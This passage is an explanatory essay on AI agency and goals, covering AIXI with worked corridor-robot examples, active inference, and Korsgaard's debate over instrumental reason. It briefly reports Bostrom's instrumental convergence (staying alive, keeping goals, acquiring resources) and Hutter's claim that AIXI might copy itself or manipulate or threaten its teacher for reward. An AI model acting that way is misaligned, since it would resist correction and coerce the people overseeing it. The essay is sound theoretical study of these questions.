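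Bostrom's thesis is about agents in general, while Marcus Hutter's AIXI is one particular agent, defined exactly. It combines an ideal predictor with an ideal planner and has no other parts except a place for rewards. AIXI lives through steps numbered from 1 to m. At each step it takes an action a, and then receives an observation o and a reward r. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for its action at step k in one line:

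aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each "max" and Σ show what that symbol ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that gives the largest value. The last sum covers every program q that would output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ if given the actions a₁ to aₘ. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

Each program q at the right-hand end of the formula is a complete theory of the world, since it determines what AIXI will observe and what reward it will receive for any actions it takes. AIXI discards every program that would have produced a different past and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), which favours short programs just as Legg and Hutter's measure favours simple environments. This follows Epicurus in keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, and Ockham in preferring simple ones.

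The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. AIXI works out this total for each possible future and averages the totals using the programs' weights. The formula alternates between "max" and Σ because AIXI chooses its own actions but has to average over what the world might do in response. AIXI calculates backwards from the last step, takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

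We can work this out by hand for the corridor if we keep only two programs. The robot starts in cell 1 and runs for three steps, and a lamp is in cell 2. Program A is 10 bits long, and in its world the left box gives a reward of 5, the right box gives 1 and the lamp is off. Program B is 12 bits long, and in its world the rewards are swapped and the lamp is on. The weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI gives A a probability of 80 per cent and B 20 per cent.

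| Plan | Reward if A is right | Reward if B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the left box | 5 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Go straight to the right box | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Move right once, look at the lamp, then choose | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last plan works because both boxes are two moves from cell 2, and the robot will have two moves left. AIXI therefore begins by walking away from the box that is probably better. If the lamp is off, it discards program B, turns round and opens the left box on its last step. It looks at the lamp because the information adds 0.8 points on average, even though nobody told it to look at lamps or rewarded it for learning.

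### Where AIXI's goal comes from

AIXI receives its reward from outside, as part of what it perceives. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains that people will eventually be the agent's environment, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". If people reward different things, the same formula produces different behaviour. A practical approximation of AIXI has shown this on a small scale. The same program learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and the arcade game Pacman by trial and error, with no knowledge of the rules.

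If we delete the rewards from the formula, the sum in square brackets is zero for every future, so all plans tie, however good the forecasts are. Hutter suggests breaking ties by taking the first plan in dictionary order, which is why the unscored corridor robot opened the left box on every run.

The case is different when an agent can receive rewards but its world happens to give none. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI begins uncertain about everything, including the rewards. After a thousand steps without a reward, some of the programs that fit the past will still predict one later, and AIXI will act on those predictions, so it would keep searching an empty corridor. The tie therefore appears only when the agent has no place for rewards, and an agent that has one may be active long before anyone gives it anything to pursue.

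The goal need not be a reward signal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the total reward with a utility function that scores whole histories of actions and observations. In one version, which other researchers had already proposed, the agent seeks surprise and explores for that reason alone. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for any utility function that is *continuous*, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the score.

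Some discontinuous utility functions have no best policy, even for a perfect planner. For example, a button might give a reward of 1 − 1/t when first pressed at step t, and nothing after that. Whichever step an agent chooses, waiting one more step would give slightly more, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing. This is a small exception to "any goal will do", and an agent content with a reward of 0.99 could press the button at step 100.

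Having a goal doesn't guarantee that AIXI will do much to achieve it, either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how badly chosen starting weights could make AIXI almost certain that it will get no reward for the rest of its life if it ever departs from some routine. Suppose the routine is to stay in cell 1, which brings a little reward. AIXI stays, so it never finds out that the belief is false. Its planning is flawless and its forecasts of what it sees may be excellent, but its forecasts about the moves it never makes are wrong. Making the agent explore occasionally can fix this.

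### How instrumental goals arise

AIXI's interest in the lamp was an instrumental goal, and such goals need only a final goal and means-ends reasoning. Similarly, the robot wants to open the right box, so it must reach cell 4, which takes three moves, but its battery has charge for only two. It therefore plugs itself into the charger in cell 1 before it leaves. Its scoring ranks the boxes and doesn't include battery charge, but an observer would see a robot that wants to charge its battery. If the left box had the higher score, one move would be enough and the robot wouldn't charge first.

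A longer corridor shows why many different goals can lead to the same instrumental goal. This corridor has 100 cells, numbered 0 to 99. The robot starts in cell 50, which has a charger, with enough charge for ten moves, and its final goal is to reach one particular cell. It can reach 21 of the possible goals without charging, cells 40 to 60, including the cell it is already in. The other 79 all require it to charge first, so somebody who knew nothing about the robot's goal could still make a good guess that it would charge next.

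Bostrom calls this pattern *instrumental convergence*, and expects many intelligent agents to want to keep existing, keep their present goals, think better, improve their technology and acquire resources. Hutter thinks AIXI would probably improve itself, and make copies of itself if it believed they would be useful. He also lists manipulating or threatening its teacher to get more reward. These would not be drives like hunger. Bostrom compares them to filling in a tax return, which most people do each year without anyone saying they have a drive to do it.

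How far an agent pursues intelligence and resources depends on its circumstances as well as its goals. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. Even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then gather more resources to count them again and again, because each check would make success very slightly more likely. It would have no reason to stop unless checking had a drawback or it had something else worth doing.

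### Agents that are part of the world

Nobody could build AIXI. Hutter describes it as only *limit-computable*, which means a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, but nobody could be sure when they had settled. He defined a cut-down version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its computing time doubles with each extra bit of program length, so allowing programs of 100 bits, about as long as a twelve-letter word, multiplies the time by roughly 10^30.

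A deeper problem is that AIXI is outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei, who is like AIXI, plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons and can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it, and her mind is too small to hold a full model of it. *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI* points out that AIXI might drop an anvil on itself because it has no model of itself. So a goal and good planning aren't enough even for self-preservation, since the agent's predictions must also include the fact that it can break.

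An agent can also run into trouble when it predicts its own behaviour. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that can take five dollars or ten and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, and before acting it looks for a proof of what each choice would bring. Suppose it proved the statement "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". It would then take the five and never the ten, and in standard logic an "if" sentence counts as true when its first part is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and by Löb's theorem, any statement that provably has this property can itself be proved. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

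This agent has a clear goal and fails because its predictions are faulty, so the example doesn't count against Hume. It shows that working out "what would follow from each available action" is harder than the corridor example suggests. The corridor robot avoids this problem because it works out the result of every plan without forecasting which plan it will choose. Real agents also store their goals inside the world, where a fault or careless repair could change them.

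### Possible agents and likely ones

According to the orthogonality thesis, nearly every combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but this doesn't help predict which goal a machine will have. Bostrom acknowledges this limitation in a footnote, where he notes that it might still be very hard to give a highly intelligent machine the goal one wants. The thesis is a reply to people who think that intelligence guarantees good aims, and it gives no reason to expect bad ones.

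Bostrom also thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human values, because the first goal is much simpler. That is plausible if a programmer writes the goal into the machine, as the owner of the corridor robot does. It is less clear when a machine gets its goals from training, since nobody writes them down and a goal that is short to describe isn't necessarily easier to learn. The human writing that a model learns from contains far more examples of people caring about friends and money than of anybody caring only about pi.

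Training can also make it harder to separate goals from skills. A habit learner that has found the right-hand box a thousand times has acquired a tendency to go right in cells 1, 2 and 3. That tendency is both its skill and its goal, so there is no separate score to swap. Making it open the left-hand box would require retraining, and it would lose what it had learned. But a trained system can keep the two separate, as V-JEPA 2 did when it planned towards subgoals that people supplied. One such design is enough to support a thesis about what is possible, but a forecast about a particular system depends on that system's design.

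In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that real AI systems don't have cleanly separate modules for prediction and steering, and argue that very good prediction requires steering. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves may have to design an experiment, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next involves choosing a means to an end.

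### Learning what is true and learning what to want

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think that training affects predictions and aims very differently. Better training brings forecasts closer together because they are all about the same world. If a system keeps making a particular mistake in its forecasts, its builders can often correct it by adding data and computing power, without knowing what caused it. They can't correct its aims this way. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled, and making both more skilled wouldn't bring their aims closer. Likewise, the extra computing power that corrects a system's forecasts might only make it better at pursuing something its builders never wanted.

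Proponents of this view support it with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. We can check the probabilities against the world, but the theorem allows any utility function.

An obvious reply is that builders shape a system's aims by grading what it does as well as what it predicts. A system that goes to the wrong box in training gets a low grade. Although there is no universal standard for aims, training needs only the builders' standard. Training doesn't completely fix predictions either, because two systems can make the same predictions on every example they have seen and different predictions on the next one. On this view, aims and predictions differ only in how far training fixes them.

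The corridor example shows the limits of this reply. Suppose that in every training run the right box is red and pays 5, while the left box is blue and pays 1. A robot that aims at the right-hand box, one that aims at the red box and one that aims at the higher payment will all behave identically and get perfect grades. Now somebody swaps the boxes, so that the red box, which still pays 5, is on the left. All three robots may wrongly predict that it is on the right, but one look down the corridor will correct that mistake, and each has a reason to look because a false belief about the boxes could spoil its plans. After looking, the first robot still goes right and the other two go left. The first robot has made no error by its own standard, and nothing it can see in the corridor will change its aim.

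Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that aims lack a form of correction that predictions have. The builders could still correct the aim by adding runs with the boxes swapped, and more varied training would rule out more of the wrong aims. How well this works depends on whether they think of the right variations, and on which of the remaining aims a given kind of system tends to learn. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't be used to predict which aim that will be, because it applies equally to all three robots.

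## The view that prediction can do the work of desire

On the Humean view, the corridor robot needs both forecasts and a way to score outcomes before it can pursue anything. Some cognitive scientists think that forecasts could also serve as the scoring. According to *active inference*, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an animal eats because it expects to be well fed and acts to make that expectation come true. If the theory is right, an agent with only prediction and means-ends reasoning might pursue goals, because some of its predictions would serve as its goals.

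### Changing the mind or changing the world

In active inference, an agent whose prediction fails can remove the error through perception, which changes the prediction to fit the world, or through action, which makes the prediction come true. In *The lure of free energy*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who expects to be eating pizza but senses that they aren't, and who can either drop the expectation or pick up a slice.

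Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe how prediction could move a body. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the signals it would receive if the arm were already up. The mismatch with the real signals triggers reflexes that contract the muscles until the real signals match the predicted ones. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a creature that strongly expects a body temperature of 37°C and puts on a coat because it finds cold surprising.

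Whether the agent revises a prediction or acts to make it true depends on *precision*, the weight it gives to the prediction compared with the evidence. If you think a shop is open and find the door locked, you change your mind. But an animal gives so much weight to its expectation of normal blood sugar that it keeps the expectation even when it is hungry, and the mismatch lasts until it eats.

Part of the theory's appeal is that a single process would explain perception, learning and action. It also tries to explain where goals come from, which the Humean theory of motivation doesn't attempt. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark suggest that some predictions about bodily needs have high precision from birth, while other predictions gain it through repetition or from parents and peers. On this view, a hunger striker's expectations tied to a cause have temporarily gained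 more precision than those about food. A goal can also turn into a belief. A girl who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics may work to make that true, but after enough bad results she may lower her expectations.

### Free energy

In this theory, *surprise* measures how improbable the agent thought an event was. If the agent gave the event probability p, its surprise is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. An event the agent thought certain has a surprise of 0. A probability of a half gives 0.69, and 1 per cent gives 4.61.

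Calculating surprise exactly can mean adding up probabilities over every possible state of the world, which would take a brain far too long. The theory therefore uses *free energy*, F, which is easier to calculate and never smaller than the surprise. In slightly simplified notation, Levine gives it as:

F = KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − ln p(x)

Here x is what the agent observes, z is the hidden state of the world, and q is the agent's belief about z. The last term, −ln p(x), is the surprise. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how badly one set of probabilities matches another, and is 0 when the two are identical. It compares the agent's belief with the ideal belief, p(z | x), which follows from the evidence by the rules of probability. The agent can find F without first working out the ideal belief by using an equivalent form of the formula.

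Suppose the robot starts in cell 1 or cell 2 and believes they are equally likely. It then sees a light, which appears 90 per cent of the time in cell 2 and 10 per cent of the time in cell 1. The robot had given this observation a probability of 0.5, so its surprise is 0.69. If it still believes the cells are equally likely, its free energy is 1.20. If it becomes 90 per cent confident that it is in cell 2, its free energy falls to 0.69. Revising its beliefs can't lower its free energy any further, because what remains is the surprise of the observation. The robot would have to act to avoid such surprises in future.

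### Where the goal enters

To choose an action, the agent compares possible futures. It calculates the *expected free energy*, G, of each plan π, and favours plans with a low G. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, give a formula whose main parts are *risk* and *ambiguity*:

G(π) = KL(Q(s | π) ‖ P*(s)) + E[H(P(o | s))]

Risk, the KL term, measures the gap between Q(s | π), the agent's forecast of the states s that the plan would lead to, and P*(s), its *preference distribution*. Ambiguity is the other term. In it, H(P(o | s)) is the average surprise of the observations o that the agent would make in a state, even if it knew which state it was in, and E averages this over the states that the plan might lead to. The agent adds up risk and ambiguity over the steps of the plan. The full formula also subtracts an amount for what the agent would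 learn about how its world works.

The agent's goal is in P*, which the theory describes as what the agent expects, given the kind of agent it is. In an example from Junker and colleagues, an agent that prefers the outcome of tasting coffee gives it a high probability in P*. A plan that includes pouring a cup therefore has lower risk than one that doesn't.

We can also turn the corridor robot's scores of 1 for the left box and 5 for the right box into expectations. Raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score gives 2.72 and 148.41. Dividing each by their total gives the probabilities the robot assigns to the boxes, about 0.018 for the left and 0.982 for the right. Each plan's result is certain, so its risk is the surprise of that result, which is −ln 0.018, or about 4.02, for the left box and −ln 0.982, or about 0.02, for the right box. The robot goes right to minimise surprise, just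 as it went right to maximise its score. If we also count opening neither box, which scores 0, that outcome has a surprise of 5.02 and the other two figures barely change.

The two methods agree because each surprise is a fixed number, here about 5.02, minus the score, so the highest score gives the lowest surprise. This conversion of scores into probabilities is usually called *softmax*. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) uses it to relate utilities to preferences. Levine notes that we can write any bounded utility function over observations as a probability distribution in this way, so the conversion rules out almost no goals.

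Ambiguity can change the robot's choice. Suppose a lamp in cell 2 flickers at random and is on half the time, so the robot learns nothing from it. Walking past it adds 0.69 to the ambiguity of going right. This table counts risk only for the final outcome.

| Scores (left, right) | Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | Open left box | 4.02 | 0 | 4.02 |
| 1 and 5 | Open right box | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
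| 1 and 1.5 | Open left box | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 and 1.5 | Open right box | 0.47 | 0.69 | 1.17 |

The robot walks past the lamp to reach a box that scores 5, but not to reach one that scores 1.5. An active inference agent therefore has an interest in informative surroundings that doesn't come from the boxes' scores. An ordinary planner seeks information only when the information would help with something else, as AIXI did when it went to look at a lamp. Levine describes the direct interest in information as a less computationally demanding substitute for that kind of planning.

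### Whether the desire has gone

The robot that expects the right box makes the same choices as the robot that scores it highly, so we can't tell from those choices whether desire has been eliminated or only renamed. We can instead check whether the 0.982 in the robot's preference distribution changes when its forecast does. Suppose somebody builds a wall between cells 2 and 3. The robot now forecasts that no plan will open the right box, but the 0.982 stays the same, and if the wall comes down the robot sets off again. Because the number isn't revised to match the forecast, it works like an item on the shopper's list rather than an entry in the detective's notes.

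Torresan and colleagues tested how much depends on these preferences. Simulated agents started in the top left corner of a nine-square grid, with the bottom right corner as the goal. The agents knew where they were but had to learn where each move led. Of the 256 plans they considered, six reached the goal. Some agents had a fixed preference for the goal alone, while others also had a preferred square for each step on the way. The best group had a definite preferred square at every step, and all ten of its agents succeeded on every attempt from the eighth onwards. Agents with only a final goal did worse, but they eventually found all six routes. At least 60 per cent of them succeeded on most later attempts.

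The agents with only a final goal sometimes rated a plan that failed above one that worked. They had rarely tried the failing plan, so their forecast of where it led was vague. A vague forecast can match a definite preference for one square better than a confident forecast of a different square. This pushed the agents to try unfamiliar plans.

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the preferences and the agents then minimised free energy. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function", and that minimising free energy doesn't produce goals by itself. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* similarly distinguishes agents without preferences, which minimise free energy by fitting their models to the world, from agents with preferences, which also have to bring about what they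 prefer.

### The dark room

If we remove the preference distribution and tell an agent only to avoid surprise, it should go wherever its predictions are most reliable. In the corridor with the flickering lamp, opening the left box and staying put both have a surprise of 0, while going right has a surprise of 0.69. The robot would never go right, however good the right box was, and it would have no reason to prefer either of the other two plans. An animal that sought only to avoid surprise might find a dark, quiet room and stay there until it starved. Critics call this the *dark-room problem*.

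Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) answered this problem in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which is written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, distinguished H(s), which measures how varied an agent's sensations s are, from H(s | m), which measures how surprising they are on average to an agent with a model m. A dark room has a low H(s), but H(s | m) is high for an animal whose model leads it to expect light and activity. Similarly, somebody who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty has little to look at but is still surprised. Animals that live in caves have models that lead them to expect darkness, so it does not surprise them.

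Thornton, the theorist, argued that if an agent can have any model at all, we can always find one that makes its behaviour unsurprising, so the theory is true by definition. If the agent's only model is the frequencies of its sensations, the theory wrongly predicts that animals sit in the dark. Friston accepted that his principle was a tautology and compared it to natural selection, which explains animals' existence by their fitness but also defines them as fit because they exist. Clark, the philosopher, thought the principle might be "a little bit too accommodating", since it is compatible with so many ways of living.

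Friston's answer explains why a surprise-minimiser needn't sit in the dark, but the explanation relies entirely on the agent's model. It also addresses only the first of three charges that *The Problems with Prediction* distinguishes: that such agents would avoid all stimulation, that the theory can't explain play and exploration, and that it becomes trivial once we let evolution supply whatever expectations are needed.

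The theory is less trivial if it says that an animal expects whatever is normal for its kind. Schwarz objects that what is typical often isn't what animals seek. Many insects have thousands of offspring, nearly all of which die very young, yet the young don't try to die. Animals also go to great lengths to mate, even though mating can be very rare. Natural selection favours behaviour that leaves more descendants, whether or not that behaviour is common. This is a strong objection to deriving goals from frequencies, but not to a theory in which evolution builds in particular expectations for particular purposes.

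In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) argued that the proposed solutions either conflict with the evidence or require too much computation. He thought the free energy principle might avoid both problems, but only as an idealised model that is literally false of real creatures.

In 2020 the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the problem. They worried that the standard answer amounted only to the claim that agents avoid dark rooms because they predict they won't stay in them. Van de Cruys and colleagues, one of two groups that replied, argued that these predictions are optimistic. An agent keeps expecting adequate blood sugar even in a famine, and this makes it look for food. The optimism must also be realistic, because an agent that expects too much will soon lose confidence. In placebo experiments, for example, the strength of pain relief depended on how confidently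 people expected it.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues instead argued in *Curious Inferences* that an agent wanting to minimise surprise over a long period has to learn about the world, so it will leave the room and accept more surprise now to have less later.

Sun and Firestone answered both groups in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They imagined a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip that supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat that keeps the temperature perfect. The room would satisfy every optimistic prediction about the body, but few people would stay. People may also predict seeing friends and going on hikes, but these predictions are optimistic only if people want them to come true. A hermit's optimistic prediction might be a day alone, because that is what the hermit wants, so calling a prediction "optimistic" already assumes a desire. Learning doesn't explain why people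 replay favourite songs that can teach them little, or why a dying patient with no long future left to predict may finally take an exciting trip.

They also raised a problem about pessimistic predictions. Before a night out, you might predict that you will drink too much, and so take less cash. If predictions worked as goals, this one should make you drink more. A defender could reply that only high-precision predictions drive action, and this one is low-precision. But you may be very confident that you will drink too much. The defender then has to explain why that confidence leads you to act against the prediction, and the easiest explanation is that you don't want it to come true.

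Commenting on Sun and Firestone's original article in *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) raised a different objection, about speed. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If your brain passes on only the message "wrong", it will need many guesses to reach the right answer, like a parent offering one food after another to a fussy toddler. If it passes on everything that differs from what you expected, the message is as long as a full description of the elephant, so the brain has saved nothing. Klein accepts that error signals work well for some tasks, such as controlling movement. His objection counts against active inference as an account of how brains make fast decisions, but a slow agent could still have goals.

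### One kind of state or two

In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press gave evidence that a single kind of state can't serve as both belief and desire. When you reach for a mug, the theory requires your brain to predict that your hand is already there, and to give that prediction a lot of weight. This leaves less weight for sensory evidence, so your brain should largely ignore where your hand really is until it arrives. But people can watch their hand and correct its path when something disturbs it. Belief and desire can also conflict in illness. Some people with drug addictions expect no pleasure from a drug but feel a strong compulsion to take it, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things that they believe will have no effect.

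Learning raises a similar problem. If someone acts on the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water", the prediction has to survive periods of thirst, or it would fade instead of making them drink. But it should change at once when they learn that the water is contaminated. Klein argued that a prediction can't easily be both that persistent and that flexible. On a belief-desire account, the person simply stops wanting the water and keeps their other beliefs.

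Junker and colleagues think that much of this dispute conflates two versions of the theory. In what they call *optimistic predictive processing*, one kind of prediction has to serve as both belief and desire, so the objections apply. *Preference predictive processing*, which uses expected free energy, stores beliefs about the world separately from preferred outcomes. If an agent of this second kind prefers seeing red and explores a world in which everything is blue, it learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Junker and colleagues conclude that this agent has desires, even though its designers write them as probabilities.

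In the standard models, evidence about the world doesn't revise the probabilities that represent preferred outcomes. A supporter of the theory can reply that these preferences are still beliefs, because in this field a "belief" is any set of probabilities. But this reply is only about the word "belief", and whether evidence revises the probabilities matters more than what they are called.

Some researchers have let experience revise an agent's preferences. In simulations by Noor Sajid and others, an agent explored freely and then came to prefer whatever it had observed most often. When it met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare it to a diner who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that they must like it, and eats it for the rest of their life. This agent gets its goals from prediction without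 anyone choosing them, so it comes closer than the others to the theory's original promise. But someone still had to give it a rule to prefer what is familiar.

Recent formal work mostly treats active inference as a different way of organising beliefs and preferences. According to *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), active inference differs from a related method, *control as inference*, mainly in how reward enters the model. Levine presents active inference and utility maximisation as two views that share a basic mathematical structure.

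The change of form can still be useful. Torresan and colleagues point out that it puts perception, planning and learning under one objective, without a separate bonus for exploring. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* extends preferences to the agent's own beliefs, so the agent weighs how much it would like to believe something against the cost of changing its mind. This can model Aesop's fox, who preferred to believe that the grapes were sour. But the model still treats beliefs and preferences as distinct components.

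### Curiosity and keeping options open

Sajid's agent had no particular end when it began to explore. Researchers have designed other drives that don't specify an end, and two of the best known are curiosity and empowerment. An agent can calculate both from its predictions, so they may seem to show that prediction can produce goals by itself.

*Curiosity*, in the form that Deepak Pathak and others introduced in 2017, rewards an agent for prediction error, so the agent seeks out places where its model predicts badly. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, reports that in experiments with games, curious agents learned to find their way through new levels faster than agents that had trained only to win. But in the corridor, a robot that sought only prediction error would stand beside the flickering lamp forever, because it could never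 learn to predict a random flicker. Rewarding the agent for what it learns instead of for its errors would avoid this.

The robot that avoids the lamp and the robot that stands beside it can make the same predictions and calculate the same surprise, but one penalises surprise and the other rewards it. The predictions don't determine which a robot should do, so "minimise surprise" is as much a scoring rule as "maximise surprise".

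*Empowerment* measures how much control an agent has over its future. Klyubin and others proposed it in 2005, and Kapelko gives the formula:

𝔈 = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent's sensors register after them. I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result, and "max" is the largest value that any way of choosing actions could give. Empowerment is high when an agent can reliably reach many different results.

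When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. We can calculate it for the corridor robot over two steps, using logarithms to base 2.

| Position | Cells the robot could be in after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 bits |
| Cell 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.32 bits |
| Cell 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 bits |
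| Cell 0 or 4, box open | Only the one it is in | 0 bits |

A robot that maximised empowerment would move from cell 1 to cell 2 and stay there. It would never open either box, because that ends the run and leaves it with no options. Its designer programmed it to value having options, and this ranks the cells as definitely as the boxes' scores did, even though nobody programmed it to value the middle of the corridor. In a corridor of a different shape, it would go somewhere else.

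The ranking can be very sparse. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes an active inference agent that has to find food and has deliberately minimal preferences. Its designers gave equal preference to every state except those in which the agent has no energy left, which they gave a low preference. That exception is enough to make finding food an instrumental goal.

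## The view that an agent must be able to assess its ends

AIXI, the corridor robot and the active inference agents each have a ranking of outcomes that they never assess. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition think such agents lack something essential. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe practical reason as the capacity to settle through reflection what one is to do. The corridor robot works out how to reach the right box, but it never considers whether to open it, because its owner has already set that goal.

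On this view, an action is more than a movement caused by a desire. Korsgaard's *The Myth of Egoism* (1999) contrasts jumping off a cliff with falling off it. Both people end up at the bottom, but only the jumper determines what happens. Korsgaard thinks reasoning and choosing are active in the same way as jumping.

### A rule that somebody could break

Her best-known argument starts from a rule that hardly anybody disputes, which is that people should take the means to their ends. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, a paper first published in 1997, looks for the source of this rule's authority. The argument runs roughly as follows:

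1. A rule can guide somebody only if they could break it.
2. Suppose that a person's end is whatever they want most, and that what they want most is whatever they actually pursue.
3. Then nobody can break the rule about means. If I plan to see the dentist but stay at home, it turns out that I wanted to stay at home more, and I took excellent means to that.
4. To make failure possible, we must separate a person's ends from what they pursue. We could say that their ends are what they have reason to want, or what they "really" want.
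5. Either way, we have to add that they ought to pursue those ends even when something else tempts them. The rule about means doesn't include this, so it depends on a further claim about ends.

Korsgaard concludes that there can be no requirement to take the means unless there are also ends that reason requires.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates the worry with the king in *The Little Prince*. The king boasts that even the sun obeys him, but he consults an almanac and orders the sunset for the time it gives. Nobody disobeys him, because he commands only what would happen anyway.

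Korsgaard also distinguishes recommending an action from predicting it. Suppose "you ought to see a dentist" meant only that you would go if you understood what a visit would do for you. It would then be a prediction, like saying that a colleague who left an hour ago ought to be home by now. We can sometimes predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when somebody criticises them, but reason doesn't require them to.

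### Ways to fail without a worthy end

Hubin replies that people can fail by the standard of their own ends, whether or not those ends are good. In his example, Amelia keeps saying things that start quarrels with her overbearing mother, although she doesn't want to quarrel. Or she might deliberately keep the peace in the hope of a healthier relationship, when only standing up to her mother would bring one. In both cases what she does conflicts with what she wants, so the rule about means can correct her.

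The corridor robot has a similar gap between the scores in its memory and the movements of its wheels. If a programming fault made it choose the second-best plan, it would open the left box while the right box still scored 5. An engineer could see that it had done badly by its own scores without asking whether either box was worth opening.

This answers step 3 but not step 5. Hubin accepts that "take the means to your ends" doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to pursue their ends. Humeans add a separate claim that a person's reasons come ultimately from what that person values. Korsgaard is therefore right that the rule about means can't be the whole of practical reason. But her argument doesn't show that the extra claim must pick out *good* ends, and Hubin thinks Humeans don't need to base reasons on anything deeper than what people value.

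Humeans may still hesitate to say that the robot has reasons. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person disposed to turn on any radio that is off, and could not see how this disposition gave the person any reason to do so. Hubin agrees, and argues that valuing something requires more than a disposition to act. A professor who tends to fall asleep in department meetings doesn't value sleeping there. The robot's score of 5 looks more like the radio disposition than like Amelia's wish for a better relationship with her mother, so Hubin and Korsgaard could agree that it gives the robot no reason to go right.

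James Dreier (1997), in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality*, made a different concession on the Humean side, that the rule to take the means to one's ends can't get its authority from a desire. A robot might have scores for its plans but no procedure for choosing the plan with the highest one. Its owner can't repair it by adding a score of 10 for "choosing the highest-scoring plan", because it would need the missing procedure to act on the new score. Dreier thought that people are in the same position, since a desire to take the means to one's ends would be useless to somebody who never took the means to anything they desired. He argued that the rule has a special status because nobody could have reasons of any kind without it. Moral rules don't have this status, so a Humean can accept this one rule of reason and still doubt the others.

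Finlay, in *Against All Reason*, goes further and denies that even this one rule is a requirement of reason. He agrees that a rule must be breakable, and looks for the most reasonable wording of the rule about means. The rule can't apply to everything people desire. Someone who longs for world peace and believes that only killing half the world's population would achieve it isn't rationally required either to start killing or to stop longing for peace. Finlay's final version therefore applies to intentions, and holds that if you intend an end and believe that some action is necessary for it, you should intend the action or give up the end.

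He then argues that nobody can break this rule. Suppose you intend to spot a kitten on the floor of a dark room and believe you must turn on the light to do so. To intend an end is to intend to do what that end requires, so you already intend to turn on the light. If you don't intend to turn it on, you no longer intend to spot the kitten.

Korsgaard's counterexample is a woman who resolves to overcome her fear of roller coasters by riding one, but walks away in terror. Finlay thinks that by then she has given up her intention to ride. He also says that smokers who resolve to quit and then light a cigarette may believe they can still quit tomorrow, so they haven't refused a *necessary* means. These readings are possible but hard to check. If the only evidence that the woman has dropped her end is that she walked away, Finlay comes close to assuming that people's ends can be read off their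 conduct, the assumption that caused the problem in step 2.

Korsgaard's deeper reply is that willing an end means committing oneself to it on later occasions too, even when it becomes difficult. People who let every fear or distraction stop them would never really will anything, and there would be no agent, only a series of impulses. Finlay answers that somebody could still break the rule often, as long as they didn't always break it. He also sees no reason why a person couldn't choose to do without this kind of self, as some Buddhist teachings recommend.

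Finlay still keeps an ordinary "ought". "If you want to open the right box, you ought to go right" is true because going right serves that end, and it is true whether the box holds gold or dust.

### Having no reason to go, and not going

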